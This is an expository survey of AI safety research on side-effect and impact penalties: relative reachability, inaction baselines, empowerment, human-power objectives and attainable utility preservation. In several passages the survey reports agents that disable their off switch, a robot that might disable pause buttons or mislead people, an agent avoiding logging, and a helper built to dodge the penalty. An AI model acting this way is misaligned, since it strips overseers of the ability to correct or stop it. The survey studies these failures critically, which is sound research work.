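Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has needed rescue from that state or a similar one. They also treat every rescue as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. Finally, they had to define a successful reset by hand. For the running robot, it meant standing upright near the starting point, so the reset policy would have no reason to pick up anything the robot had knocked over.

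### Unreachability and relative reachability

A strict rule that the agent must always be able to return would forbid it to make an omelette, since it cannot restore the eggs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use a penalty instead. At each step the agent receives

r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the task reward, s is the state the agent has reached, s′ is the baseline state, d measures the difference between them, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The reward for an omelette can outweigh the penalty for the eggs, whereas the small gain from taking a short cut through a vase should not.

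They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps from x to y, and the maximum is over everything the agent could do. The discount γ makes distant states count as less reachable. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90. With γ = 1, R is simply the agent's best chance of ever getting there.

The obvious measure of impact is then unreachability, or how hard it is to get back to the baseline:

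d_UR(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

This equals 1 after any irreversible action, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. If the task requires even one irreversible step, the agent has nothing further to lose. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over every state y in the model:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states. A state adds to the penalty only if it is harder to reach from s than from the baseline. States that are easier to reach do not reduce the penalty. Attainable utility preservation, a closely related method, replaces the states y with a set of goals.

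### Choosing the baseline

The agent's incentives depend on the choice of s′. If s′ is the starting state, the agent has a stasis incentive, which is a reason to prevent any irreversible change, even one unrelated to the agent. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a restaurant conveyor belt carrying a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, no state containing it can be reached, so the agent takes the dish off the belt.

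If the baseline s′ is the state that would exist had the agent done nothing since the start, the customer can eat. But this baseline may give the agent an offsetting incentive, a reason to undo its own achievements. In another test, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the rescued vase continues to count as a deviation, and the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward.

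The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing instead of its latest one. The agent is penalized once for each change, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by reversing it later.

Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines in small grid worlds, training each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaging over 20 runs. A hidden score reflected what the designers really wanted, with 1 for the best behaviour and 0 for the unwanted behaviour. The table shows the results for discounted relative reachability.

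| Test | Unwanted behaviour | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | takes the customer's dish | 0.8 | 0 | high | high |
| Vase | puts the rescued vase back | 0.98 | high | 0 | high |
| Box | pushes a box into a corner | 0 | high | high | high |

In the Box test, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and it cannot restore the starting state whichever way it pushes. Unreachability scored 0 with every baseline because it gives the agent no reason to prefer the push that keeps the box movable. Relative reachability does give it a reason, because once the box is in a corner, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else.

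These results show that the incentives are real, but they are weak evidence that the method would work without supervision. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the weight β for each penalty in each test and kept the one with the best hidden score, so they chose the weight already knowing the right behaviour. In the Vase test, the agent with no penalty scored 0.98, so the penalty itself created the problem that the stepwise baseline solved.

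Another experiment tested whether an agent would disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses of reachability disabled it, while agents penalised for changes in either direction did not. This is probably because the agent is switched off in the baseline and can reach very few states from there, so staying on increases reachability, which is not penalised if only losses count. However, penalising gains as well discourages useful changes.

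### A vase, a door and a winding road

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling when the next comparison begins, so the new baseline includes the vase breaking. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which simulates doing nothing from both the current state and the baseline state and compares the results.

That remedy is incomplete. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. But closing the door behind it does not reduce the penalty, because by then the vase would break by default. Comparing outcomes with inaction from the start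 gives the agent a reason to close the door, so the paper recommends that baseline, even though it also allows the agent to put a rescued vase back on the belt.

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) conclude that no existing baseline permits useful offsetting while preventing harmful offsetting. Rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays completed would remove its incentive to undo the task, but would give it an incentive to resist being switched off. They suggest using a causal model to protect whatever follows from completing the task, and letting the agent restore everything else. This seems right for the door and the vase, but someone has to tell the agent which effects were the purpose of the task and which were only a means to it.

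Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent plans over a limited window and compares the result with inaction from the start of that window. Such an agent would still close the door after going out, but it would not try to undo changes from long ago, which other people may now rely on.

All the inaction baselines also fail where doing nothing is harmful, as when an agent runs a furnace. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, which incurs no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats because doing nothing would have crashed the car and spilled the coffee anyway. Inaction can also distort the rollouts. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent jumps, but the simulated agent does nothing after leaving the ground and so cannot prepare to land.

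### Penalties from future tasks

Relative reachability does not explain why anyone should care whether a state stays reachable. The 2020 paper offers a reason, which is that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. It imagines that a second task, unknown in advance, will begin wherever the first one ends. Each possible second task is to reach a particular goal state, and the agent receives an extra reward for how well it could do:

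r_aux = β · D · Σ F(i) E[γ^N(i)]

F(i) is the probability of task i, which the paper assumes is the same for all states, and N(i) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it. D is 1 once the first task has ended and 1 − γ before that. If the only possible second task is to return to the starting state, this becomes a simple reward for reversibility.

On its own, the extra reward gives the agent a strong incentive to keep things as they are. Suppose a state x₀ will turn irreversibly into x₁ unless the agent prevents it. The paper shows that the agent gains by preventing the change whenever F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1). With γ = 0.99, the agent will interfere unless people are at least a hundred times as likely to want x₁ as x₀.

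To remove this incentive, the paper adds an imaginary second agent that has followed the baseline. If the real agent needs n steps to reach a goal and the imaginary agent needs n′, the reward for that goal is γ^max(n, n′). The real agent gets no credit for goals that would have become impossible anyway, and no extra credit for reaching a goal faster than the imaginary agent. In a world without chance, this produces the same incentives as relative reachability, and Krakovna and colleagues prove that it gives the agent no reason to interfere, though the proof does not extend to worlds with chance.

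Their hardest test is a version of Sokoban in which the agent collects coins and can get boxes stuck by pushing them into the wrong places. Coins vanish when collected, so every solution is irreversible. An agent rewarded for reversibility got both boxes stuck in the two-box version and all three in the three-box version, as did an agent with no extra reward. The exact future-task method got none stuck with two boxes, but ran out of memory with three. A neural network that approximated the method could run with three boxes, but got an average of one stuck per episode. In the sushi restaurant, adding the baseline to this approximate version cut interference from 0.64 incidents per episode to 0.05.

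### The price of the tenth vase

Relative reachability does distinguish one broken vase from a hundred, but only barely. Suppose a state records which of n vases are intact, and the agent can break vases but not mend them. With m intact vases, the agent can reach 2^m states, because it can break any combination of them. It could reach 2^n states from the baseline, in which all are intact, and can reach 2^(n−k) after breaking k. With no discounting and equal weights,

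d_RR = (2^n − 2^(n−k)) / 2^n = 1 − 2^(−k)

The penalty does not depend on the total number of vases. The first breakage adds 0.5 and the tenth adds about 0.001. The stepwise baseline gives the same values because it applies a penalty as each vase breaks. The last column of the table shows a penalty that counts vases equally in a room with ten vases.

| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Added by the latest vase | Equal count |
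|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.969 | 0.031 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1 |

Suppose β is 100 and the agent loses 1 point each time it walks round a vase. In a room with 200 vases, it would lose 200 points by avoiding them all and just under 100 by smashing them all, so it smashes them all. Raising β only raises the number of vases at which this happens. If the agent instead lost 2 points for every broken vase, it would walk round each one, however many there were.

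The problem is worse when the task itself requires damage. If the agent has to break six vases, smashing all the rest adds less than 1.6 points to its penalty. Relative reachability also penalizes the loss of the last vase least, which is the reverse of what most people would want. A museum would usually mind losing its last surviving vase more than losing the first of ten.

The logarithm of the number of reachable states is analogous to Boltzmann's logarithm of the number of microstates. In base 2, it falls by exactly 1 with each broken vase, but it doesn't depend on which states are reachable. For two vases, relative reachability gives a difference of 1/4 between "only the first is broken" and "only the second is broken", while the logarithm and the count both give zero. Relative reachability can therefore handle pairs of states where neither can be reached from the other, which a single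 entropy-like number cannot do.

Another solution is to give the states unequal weights, which Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from human feedback. Giving a weight of 1/n to each state in which only one vase is intact, and zero to all others, reproduces the equal count. The agent can reach the state "only vase 3 is intact" as long as vase 3 survives, so the penalty for breaking k vases is k/n. But a designer would choose these weights only after deciding that the vases matter equally.

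### Whose reach, and of what

Reachability depends on what the agent can do. Without discounting, a robot that holds the keys could lock people in their rooms and incur no penalty, because it can unlock the doors at any time. The formula leaves out the people's loss of freedom because it counts only the robot's options. The future-task version has the same limitation because, as *Be Considerate* (2021) notes, it rewards the agent for its own ability to complete later tasks.

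Greater skill lowers the penalty further. If a robot learns to mend vases perfectly, breaking one incurs no penalty, even if the robot never mends it. Precedence has the opposite fault, since it ignores skills the agent never uses.

A more capable agent can also extend its reach without incurring a penalty. If it takes control of a factory without making anything else unreachable, it has only gained options. Naiff and Goel explain that an agent cannot evade a penalty on lost ability by building a helper, since the helper's abilities are not its own. That is reassuring for side effects such as broken vases, but a penalty on losses does not stop an agent from gaining power.

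The description of the state matters just as much. Adding a light switch that the agent can flip in either direction doubles the number of states but leaves the fraction lost unchanged, so reversible details do no harm. But if the state records an irreversible detail, such as whether a scrap of paper is torn, then tearing the paper is penalized as much as breaking a vase.

Adding a clock to the state gives the agent a reason to postpone damage. Nobody can return to an earlier time, so the agent can lose access only to future states, and fewer of these remain as the task goes on. In a 100-step task with one vase, the penalty for breaking the vase is about 0.5 at the start but about 0.05 with ten steps left.

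If states are described in enough detail, the agent can never return to any earlier one, since it cannot put every speck of dust back in place. Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose a version that gives partial credit for reaching a similar state, in proportion to e^(−δ), where δ is the distance between the two states. Displaced dust then makes little difference, but someone has to define the distance, which includes deciding how close a replacement vase is to the original.

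The agent also needs to know which states it can reach. In the 2018 experiments, it began by assuming that it could not get from any state to any other, and revised this with experience. The penalty therefore did not count the loss of states the agent had not yet learned it could reach, which left unfamiliar parts of the world unprotected. The experiments also gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, but no such model is available in a chaotic environment. Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities instead, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, but knew of no impact penalty that did this in practice.

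### Attempts at larger problems

The exact calculation requires the reachability of every state from every other. Thirty vases, each intact or broken, give about a billion states and 10^18 pairs. Krakovna and colleagues suggested using a set of representative states instead. The 2020 neural network was a step in that direction, but it made mistakes with as few as three boxes.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which draws on this research, keeps the penalty but lets designers use any scoring function in place of the agent's ability to reach states or goals. It also replaces the fixed weight β with one that adjusts during use, which yields a guarantee on how often violations occur. That would remove the need to tune β against a hidden score. But the guarantee covers only violations as the chosen score defines them, so its value depends on how good that score is.

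*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites relative reachability as a precursor to its own work on language-model agents. It observes that researchers have mostly examined whether such agents avoid harmful actions during evaluation rather than training. Actions such as sending an email have no obvious list of reachable states, and developers who judge how hard such actions are to undo use other methods.

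*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) applies a side-effect penalty to language-model agents that ask each other for favours, some of which harm an absent team. Among favours designed as traps, the penalty reduced the share that caused this harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of requests instead of 77.5%. The researchers specified in advance what counted as harm to the absent team. This is feasible for a few known teams, but relative reachability was meant to make such lists unnecessary.

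## Irreversibility as lost ability to act: empowerment and attainable goals

Relative reachability does not penalise a robot for locking people in their rooms if it keeps the keys, even though the people can then do much less. Several researchers measure this loss directly, by how strongly someone's actions can affect what happens next or by how many goals they could achieve. On this view, an irreversible harm is a permanent loss of the ability to act.

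### Empowerment as channel capacity

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed treating an agent's surroundings as a communication channel. The agent puts a message in by choosing its actions, and the message comes out in what the agent senses later. They called the capacity of this channel empowerment. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the actions could carry:

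E(s) = max I(A; S′)

A is an action, or a fixed number of actions in a row, and S′ is the resulting state. The maximum is over all probability distributions for choosing A in state s. I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about S′.

In a world without chance, the action determines the result, so the mutual information is simply the entropy of S′. That entropy is largest when all possible results are equally likely, which gives

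E(s) = log₂ N

where N is the number of distinct states the agent can reach. Suppose a robot can step in any of four directions or stay where it is. In the middle of a room it has five distinct outcomes, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the steps, which leaves three outcomes, or 1.58 bits. If walls surround the robot, every action has the same outcome and its empowerment is zero. Over two steps, the robot in the middle of the room can reach 13 squares, or 3.70 bits.

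Randomness lowers empowerment, whereas it raises the disordering potential. If each of two buttons produces its own result 90% of the time and the other button's result 10% of the time, the robot has 0.53 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit if the buttons always worked.

Empowerment concerns what an agent could do. According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), the channel carries what the agent may, but need not, change. The random choice of actions that achieves the maximum is used only to score the state, and *Empowerment* (2013), a survey of the subject, warns against confusing it with the behavior of an empowerment-seeking agent. In a deterministic world, according to *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), such an agent moves toward the state from which it can reach the most futures.

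Irreversible actions can reduce empowerment, as when a robot breaks vases it cannot mend. If it has time to break any combination of them, each broken vase halves the number of states it can reach and so reduces its empowerment by one bit.

Empowerment is a physical quantity in the sense that the laws of nature, not anyone's preferences, determine how likely each action is to produce each result. One could in principle measure it by experiment. But it describes an agent in a situation, and someone must first specify the agent's possible actions, how far ahead to look, and which results count as different. In the original definition, the agent's sensors determine which results count as different. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out that influence counts only to the extent that the agent can observe it. A blind robot's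 ability to burn down a building might therefore add nothing to its empowerment.

The choice of sensor is more obvious for quantities that vary continuously. If a robot arm can stop anywhere on a one-metre rail, its empowerment is 6.6 bits with a sensor that resolves centimetres and 10 bits with one that resolves millimetres. With a perfect sensor it would be infinite. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) keeps it finite by adding noise to the sensor and limiting the power behind the actions, and uses a matrix to select which parts of the state the agent aims to control. Choosing a sensor is therefore another form of coarse-graining. A bit of empowerment also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of energy, since the switch for a night light and the switch for a blast furnace each provide one bit.

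### One bit and a million houses

Researchers usually design agents to increase their empowerment, which teaches them to avoid walls and pick up keys. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) considers penalising empowerment instead. This would keep an agent out of positions from which it could easily do damage, such as standing among sensitive electronics with a bucket of water, whereas an ordinary side-effect penalty applies once the agent does damage.

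"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explains that penalizing empowerment would not quite work as stated, because empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control the world, and a single crude action can do enormous harm. If an agent can either press or not press a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses, it has two possible results and so one bit of empowerment, less than half as much as the robot in the middle of an empty room. A longer horizon doesn't help. If the agent can press the button once in any of the next 60 minutes, or never, it has 61 possible results, or 5.9 bits, and it would have the same number if the button worked a toy lamp. Typing ten letters into a file gives 47 bits.

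The opposite error also occurs. If a person or a computer log records everything the agent does, each sequence of actions leaves a different record, so the agent has the maximum possible empowerment even if it changes nothing else. An agent that had to keep its empowerment low would therefore have a reason to avoid being logged, which its operators would not want.

Third, the agent could lower its penalty by destroying a vase, a problem that the disordering potential also has. Amodei and colleagues still found the example encouraging because it shows that a simple formula can capture a very general notion of influence, and they recommended looking for better variants. Weighting each result by its importance would solve the button problem, but somebody would have to supply the weights.

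### Protecting the empowerment of people

An agent has no incentive to smash vases if it aims to keep a person's empowerment high instead of keeping its own low. In 2017 Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed three empowerment-based heuristics to replace Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. One is for the robot to keep its human partner's empowerment high. The three were meant to encourage the robot to preserve itself, protect its partner and respond suitably to what the partner does. They don't require a verbal definition of "harm". For example, a robot that locks its partner in a room lowers the partner's empowerment, even if the robot is holding the key.

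Channel capacity takes a lot of computation, so later assistants have used substitutes, such as the variety of final states a person could reach. All these methods leave out what people might want, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example of the harm this can do. A person has four possible goals and three time steps, and a robot chooses between two arrangements. In the first, the robot blocks all four goals, but the person can flip any of seven switches that have no bearing on them. The person has eight choices at each step, counting "do nothing", which makes 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. In the second, the switches are frozen, but the person can achieve any one of the goals at any step, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the person's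 empowerment picks the first arrangement, in which the person can achieve none of the goals.

Empowerment also stays the same if someone swaps the controls. Suppose an interface delivers whichever of two results a person wants 90% of the time and otherwise fails. After a swap, a person who uses the controls as before never gets the result they want. Empowerment is still 0.9 bits, because the results contain just as much information about what the person was trying to do.

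These cases were constructed, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, with no useless switches or swapped controls. In 57.8% of them, the state with the most empowerment was also the state in which outcomes revealed the most about the person's goal. They also proved that being able to attain many mutually exclusive goals guarantees a minimum level of empowerment, though the reverse does not hold.

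### Counting the goals a person could attain

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham therefore count attainable goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, introduced the approach, and Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived a revised version from axioms. In the later version, a person's power is

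I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals g that the person might have. C(g) is the probability that they would attain g if they tried, with a discount for delay. The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2.

If a person can choose among k goals and be sure of attaining any of them, this measure of power equals log₂ k, the same as empowerment. The two measures can differ when the person can't be sure of the result. Suppose someone can choose between two coin tosses, one with results 1 and 2 and the other with results 3 and 4. The choice gives the person one bit of empowerment, because it determines which pair the result comes from. But the person can attain each of the four results with a probability of at most 1/2, so with ζ = 2 the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, and the person's power is log₂ 1 = 0.

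The measure also allows for human error. Suppose a robot decides how many options k to offer someone who picks the intended one with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Setting the derivative of k · C^ζ to zero gives

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options, which give the person 2.4 bits of power. A menu of 100 options would reduce that power to 1.5 bits, although the person's empowerment would rise from 4.2 to 6.6 bits.

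To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

with one term for each person. The purpose is to stop a robot from taking the last of somebody's power to give more to others. Suppose two people have one bit each and ξ = 1, so the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them drops to zero bits, that person's term alone is 1, so no gain by the other can bring the sum back down to 1. This protection is weaker than it sounds. With three people at one bit each, the sum is 1.5, and reducing one to zero raises P as long as the other two both end up with more than 2 bits. Protecting one person against gains by k others requires ξ to be at least log₂(k + 1), which is about 10 for a thousand others.

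The treatment of irreversible commands is more attractive. Carrying out such a command removes the person's ability to change their mind, so the robot has a reason to ask first, which it would not have if it maximised channel capacity. In one example, a person makes a mistake 10% of the time, and each step of delay multiplies the value of the outcome by 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, the person's discounted chance of getting what they meant is 0.89. Asking for one confirmation raises it to 0.96, and asking for a second lowers it slightly.

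Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to let people pause it in most cases but to disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. If it considers itself useful enough, it may disable the pause button too. It might also mislead people about each other's intentions when false beliefs would help them attain more goals, and it might gain more power for itself than it gives to anyone else. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether these effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase total human power as the formula measures it. Still, a disabled off switch seems a serious drawback for an objective proposed on grounds of safety.

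For this, the robot needs a list of possible goals, a model of how people would pursue each one, an estimate of how often they make mistakes, and a decision about who counts as human, but it doesn't need to know what anybody actually wants. The 2025 version also includes habits, social norms and what people expect of each other. None of these come from physics, and Heitzig and Potham call the exponents normative parameters. They also warn that a robot could arrive at a convenient but false model of people and act on it.

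The experimental evidence so far is slight. In the 2025 paper, a simulated robot shared a small grid with a person behind a locked door, and every open square was a possible goal for the person. In all five training runs the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

### A user and a bystander

Most work on assistance involves one person and one machine. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander. The environments are 5 × 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square, and a new goal appears elsewhere when they reach it. The assistant learns to help only the user, either by maximising the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal and working towards it.

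After training, they estimated how much information the bystander's actions carried about the state three steps later. They counted the bystander as disempowered if this was less than it would have been had the assistant acted at random. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each level of assistant ability, and the table shows how often the bystander was disempowered.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
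|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Under the paper's definition any drop counts, however small, so chance differences alone could produce rates near 50%. The 96% is much harder to explain that way. The goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistant treated these movements as noise. The other assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random when calculating the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to intervene.

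In other layouts the assistant stood on the bystander's goal, or built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it. In one, the bystander began trapped in a corner by a box, which the assistant never moved because the user had no use for that corner. This counts as disempowerment when the assistant is compared with one acting at random, which would sometimes have moved the box, but not when it is compared with one that did nothing.

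Yang and colleagues argue that relative reachability and similar measures would miss many of these losses, because a state may remain reachable while the bystander no longer has any say in whether it comes about. But their own measure can fall merely because someone behaves more predictably, since it uses the information that people's actions carry under their modelled behaviour, not the most they could carry.

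As a remedy, Yang and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the two people's empowerment. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 further layouts. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached significantly fewer goals. The method also gave both people equal weight, for which Yang and colleagues know of no objective justification, and it required the assistant to know what actions each bystander could take.

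### Attainable utility preservation

Alexander Turner (TurnTrout) proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP) on LessWrong in 2018. He started from the view that earlier researchers had gone wrong by looking for "effects on the world". He defines impact as "change to our ability to achieve goals", which he says is not a matter of particle positions and is not quite the same as reachability or empowerment.

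In one example, he compares rotating a distant shell of the universe, which nobody can ever visit, by 180 degrees with ruining the Earth but leaving one person what they need to survive. The rotation is a vastly larger physical change, and it makes every state with the old arrangement unreachable. Yet it would hardly affect anyone's plans, while ruining the Earth would wreck nearly all of them. Physics still matters indirectly. Turning the planet into paperclips has a high impact partly because it permanently uses up free energy, some of which almost any other goal would have needed.

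The formula gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. Q_i(s, a) is the score it could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent receives

r − (λ / scale) · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

where r is the task reward, ∅ means doing nothing and λ sets the strictness. The scale makes penalties comparable across situations. Turner first used the penalty for a tiny reference action, such as making one paperclip. Later versions, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* explains, can use the size of the scores attainable after doing nothing.

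AUP penalizes gains in the ability to achieve auxiliary goals as much as losses, which can deter an agent from disabling its off switch. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that someone is about to switch it off, after which it would score zero on everything. Its three auxiliary goals are to be in the left, middle or right square of a row, and each is worth 1. Disabling the switch raises its expected score on each goal by 0.95, so the average change is 0.95. If the reference action has an impact of 0.5, the scaled penalty is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. This exceeds the task's maximum value of 1, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

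Counting losses also removes the incentive to break a vase to get rid of the option, provided that some auxiliary goal involves the vase. Pressing the button that cuts off electricity to a million houses will carry a large penalty if the auxiliary goals need mains electricity. If they don't, and the agent runs on a battery, the penalty may be close to zero.

Turner's definition concerns our ability to achieve goals, but the formula measures the agent's. He used the agent's ability as a stand-in because ours is complicated to specify, and he also thought it led to better behaviour. The stand-in is plausible for goals that need energy or working machinery, but much less so for abilities that only people have or need.

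### From small grids to SafeLife

Turner's first tests used small grid worlds, including the sushi belt, the rescued vase and an off switch. An AUP agent that could plan with a simulator behaved well in all of them, though in one it entered a dog's path only near the end of its plan. A version that learned by trial and error had trouble with the off switch, because it could compare the effects of waiting over only a single step. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) then used randomly generated auxiliary goals, again in toy environments.

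SafeLife is a harder test. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent walks through the grid, and no cell next to it can come to life or die, so it can disrupt a moving pattern by coming close. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced the benchmark to measure side effects, and judged that both AUP and relative reachability needed more research before anyone could use them in worlds this large. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), notes that the earlier tests had a handful of fixed layouts with one immediate side effect in each, whereas SafeLife generates its layouts at random, offers many ways to do damage and lets the consequences spread over time.

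In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. To their surprise, a single randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to avoid many side effects while still completing its tasks, with a modest loss of performance.

Turner explains such results by comparing power to a currency. Destroying the means to one goal tends to destroy the means to many others, so the choice of goals matters less than one would expect. SafeLife supports this for worlds where damage visibly changes a pattern of cells. A leaked password, however, changes very little that an agent observes and may not affect its ability to pursue a random goal.

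### Objections and later standing

Rohin Shah doubted that an AUP agent could do anything useful. He pointed out that a penalty large enough to forbid every action would satisfy all but one of the criteria Turner had set for a good impact measure. He thought it was hard for any measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do useful work. Turner proposed starting with a tiny impact budget and raising it slowly until the agent becomes useful. He conceded that nobody can tell what new plans the next increase will allow until they try it.

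Victoria Krakovna, whose relative reachability method penalises only losses, questioned AUP's penalty on gains. In the off-switch test, the switch could be a supervisor's control, which the agent should respect, or an obstacle, which it should remove. AUP treats the two alike, so an agent using it may perform worse than safety requires.

Other objections concern ways around the penalty. Turner argued that building a powerful successor has about as much impact as becoming one. In reply, a commenter described an agent that builds a strong helper to pursue its real task. The helper would switch to an auxiliary goal whenever the agent asked, so that the agent's own scores on the auxiliary goals never changed. Turner listed other tricks, such as delaying an effect until after the period that the penalty covers. He proposed an extra check that rejects any action that doesn't advance the task more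 than doing nothing would. He hoped that every trick would need at least one step that fails this check, but did not prove it.

Opinions of the work were still divided when LessWrong users later reviewed it. One wrote that it had made more progress than they had believed possible, while another's review was negative on balance. Turner thought he had explained the main idea badly. By then he considered power-seeking the worst feature of goal-directed agents, and he proposed a simpler penalty on increases in an agent's ability to achieve its own goal, which needs no auxiliary goals. He has since also rejected the post's premise that a reward function specifies what a trained system is trying to do. He now thinks that rewards shape a system during training, and that avoiding a penalty would not necessarily become one of the system's goals.

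The method is now used mainly as a component of other work, including *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Heitzig and Potham describe their measure of capability as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. Their measure applies Turner's definition directly to people, so it needs the model of human goals and behaviour that AUP was designed to avoid.

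## Whether physics can decide which differences count

Every impact measure starts with someone's choice of what to record, such as the squares of a grid, sensor readings or a million assorted variables. Researchers disagree about whether physics can settle this choice. If it can, an impact limit could work the same way whatever people value. Otherwise, every limit has to contain at least a partial description of human preferences.

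### The bucket and the pool

Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, imagines a robot that has to cross a shallow pool. A bucket at the near edge holds water with a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. The robot's fastest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool on the way.

Whether the robot can undo this depends on what people care about in the water. Armstrong suggests three cases. If the bucket holds just water, only the rough quantity matters, and the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If someone balanced the water's salts for an industrial process, restoring the exact balance takes a lot of difficult work. If the water is from the last bath a widow's husband took before he died, the molecules themselves matter, and nobody can get them back.

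In full physical detail, practically every action is irreversible. People call an action reversible if they can get back to a state so similar that they don't mind the difference, so reversibility already depends on their preferences. The robot can't just avoid every bucket to be safe. Almost any action would be a huge and permanent loss under some possible set of values, and a robot that avoided all such losses would never do anything. It has to know when kicking the bucket is forbidden, allowed or required. Armstrong can find nothing except human preferences to distinguish these cases, and concludes that any measure of irreversibility or low impact must include some of those preferences.

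### Power, prices and weights

Alexander Turner, who proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), replied that the argument unnecessarily assumes that an agent must look at the world and work out what it would mean for people to be minimally affected. Turner agrees that this is hard and thinks designers shouldn't attempt it. An AUP agent doesn't need to represent molecules, because its auxiliary goals can refer to its sensor readings. A reasonably far-sighted agent would walk round the bucket, because kicking it would change how well the agent could pursue most such goals. Turner thinks literal reversibility hardly matters, because the point of a limit is to stop the agent from taking power away from people, so that they can still get it to do what they want.

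Armstrong accepted that walking around the bucket does no harm in this example, but said that in others the robot will have to kick the equivalent of the bucket. Victoria Krakovna restated his objection as a dilemma. If human preferences determine the auxiliary goals, then AUP relies on preferences and Armstrong is right. If they don't, the agent may assign the same penalty to kicking a bucket with sentimental value as to kicking one without. Turner called this a cogent summary but said that he and Armstrong disagreed more deeply about what a limit on impact has to achieve.

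That seems correct, and it narrows the dispute. Preventing an AI from taking over doesn't require it to recognise that the widow's bucket matters, since the bucket doesn't affect who is in control. But Turner's reply doesn't give the AI a way to recognise this, which it would need in order to spare people's belongings as well.

Michael Cohen suggested that AUP might track something's value through the cost of replacing it. For most auxiliary goals, a refilled bucket with the same salts is about as good as the original, so the loss is roughly what the refill costs. The agent would then take more care with an expensive mixture than a cheap one, even without information about preferences. Cohen was very unsure whether AUP works this way. If it does, AUP distinguishes the industrial bucket from the ordinary one but treats the widow's bucket as ordinary, because bath water is cheap to replace.

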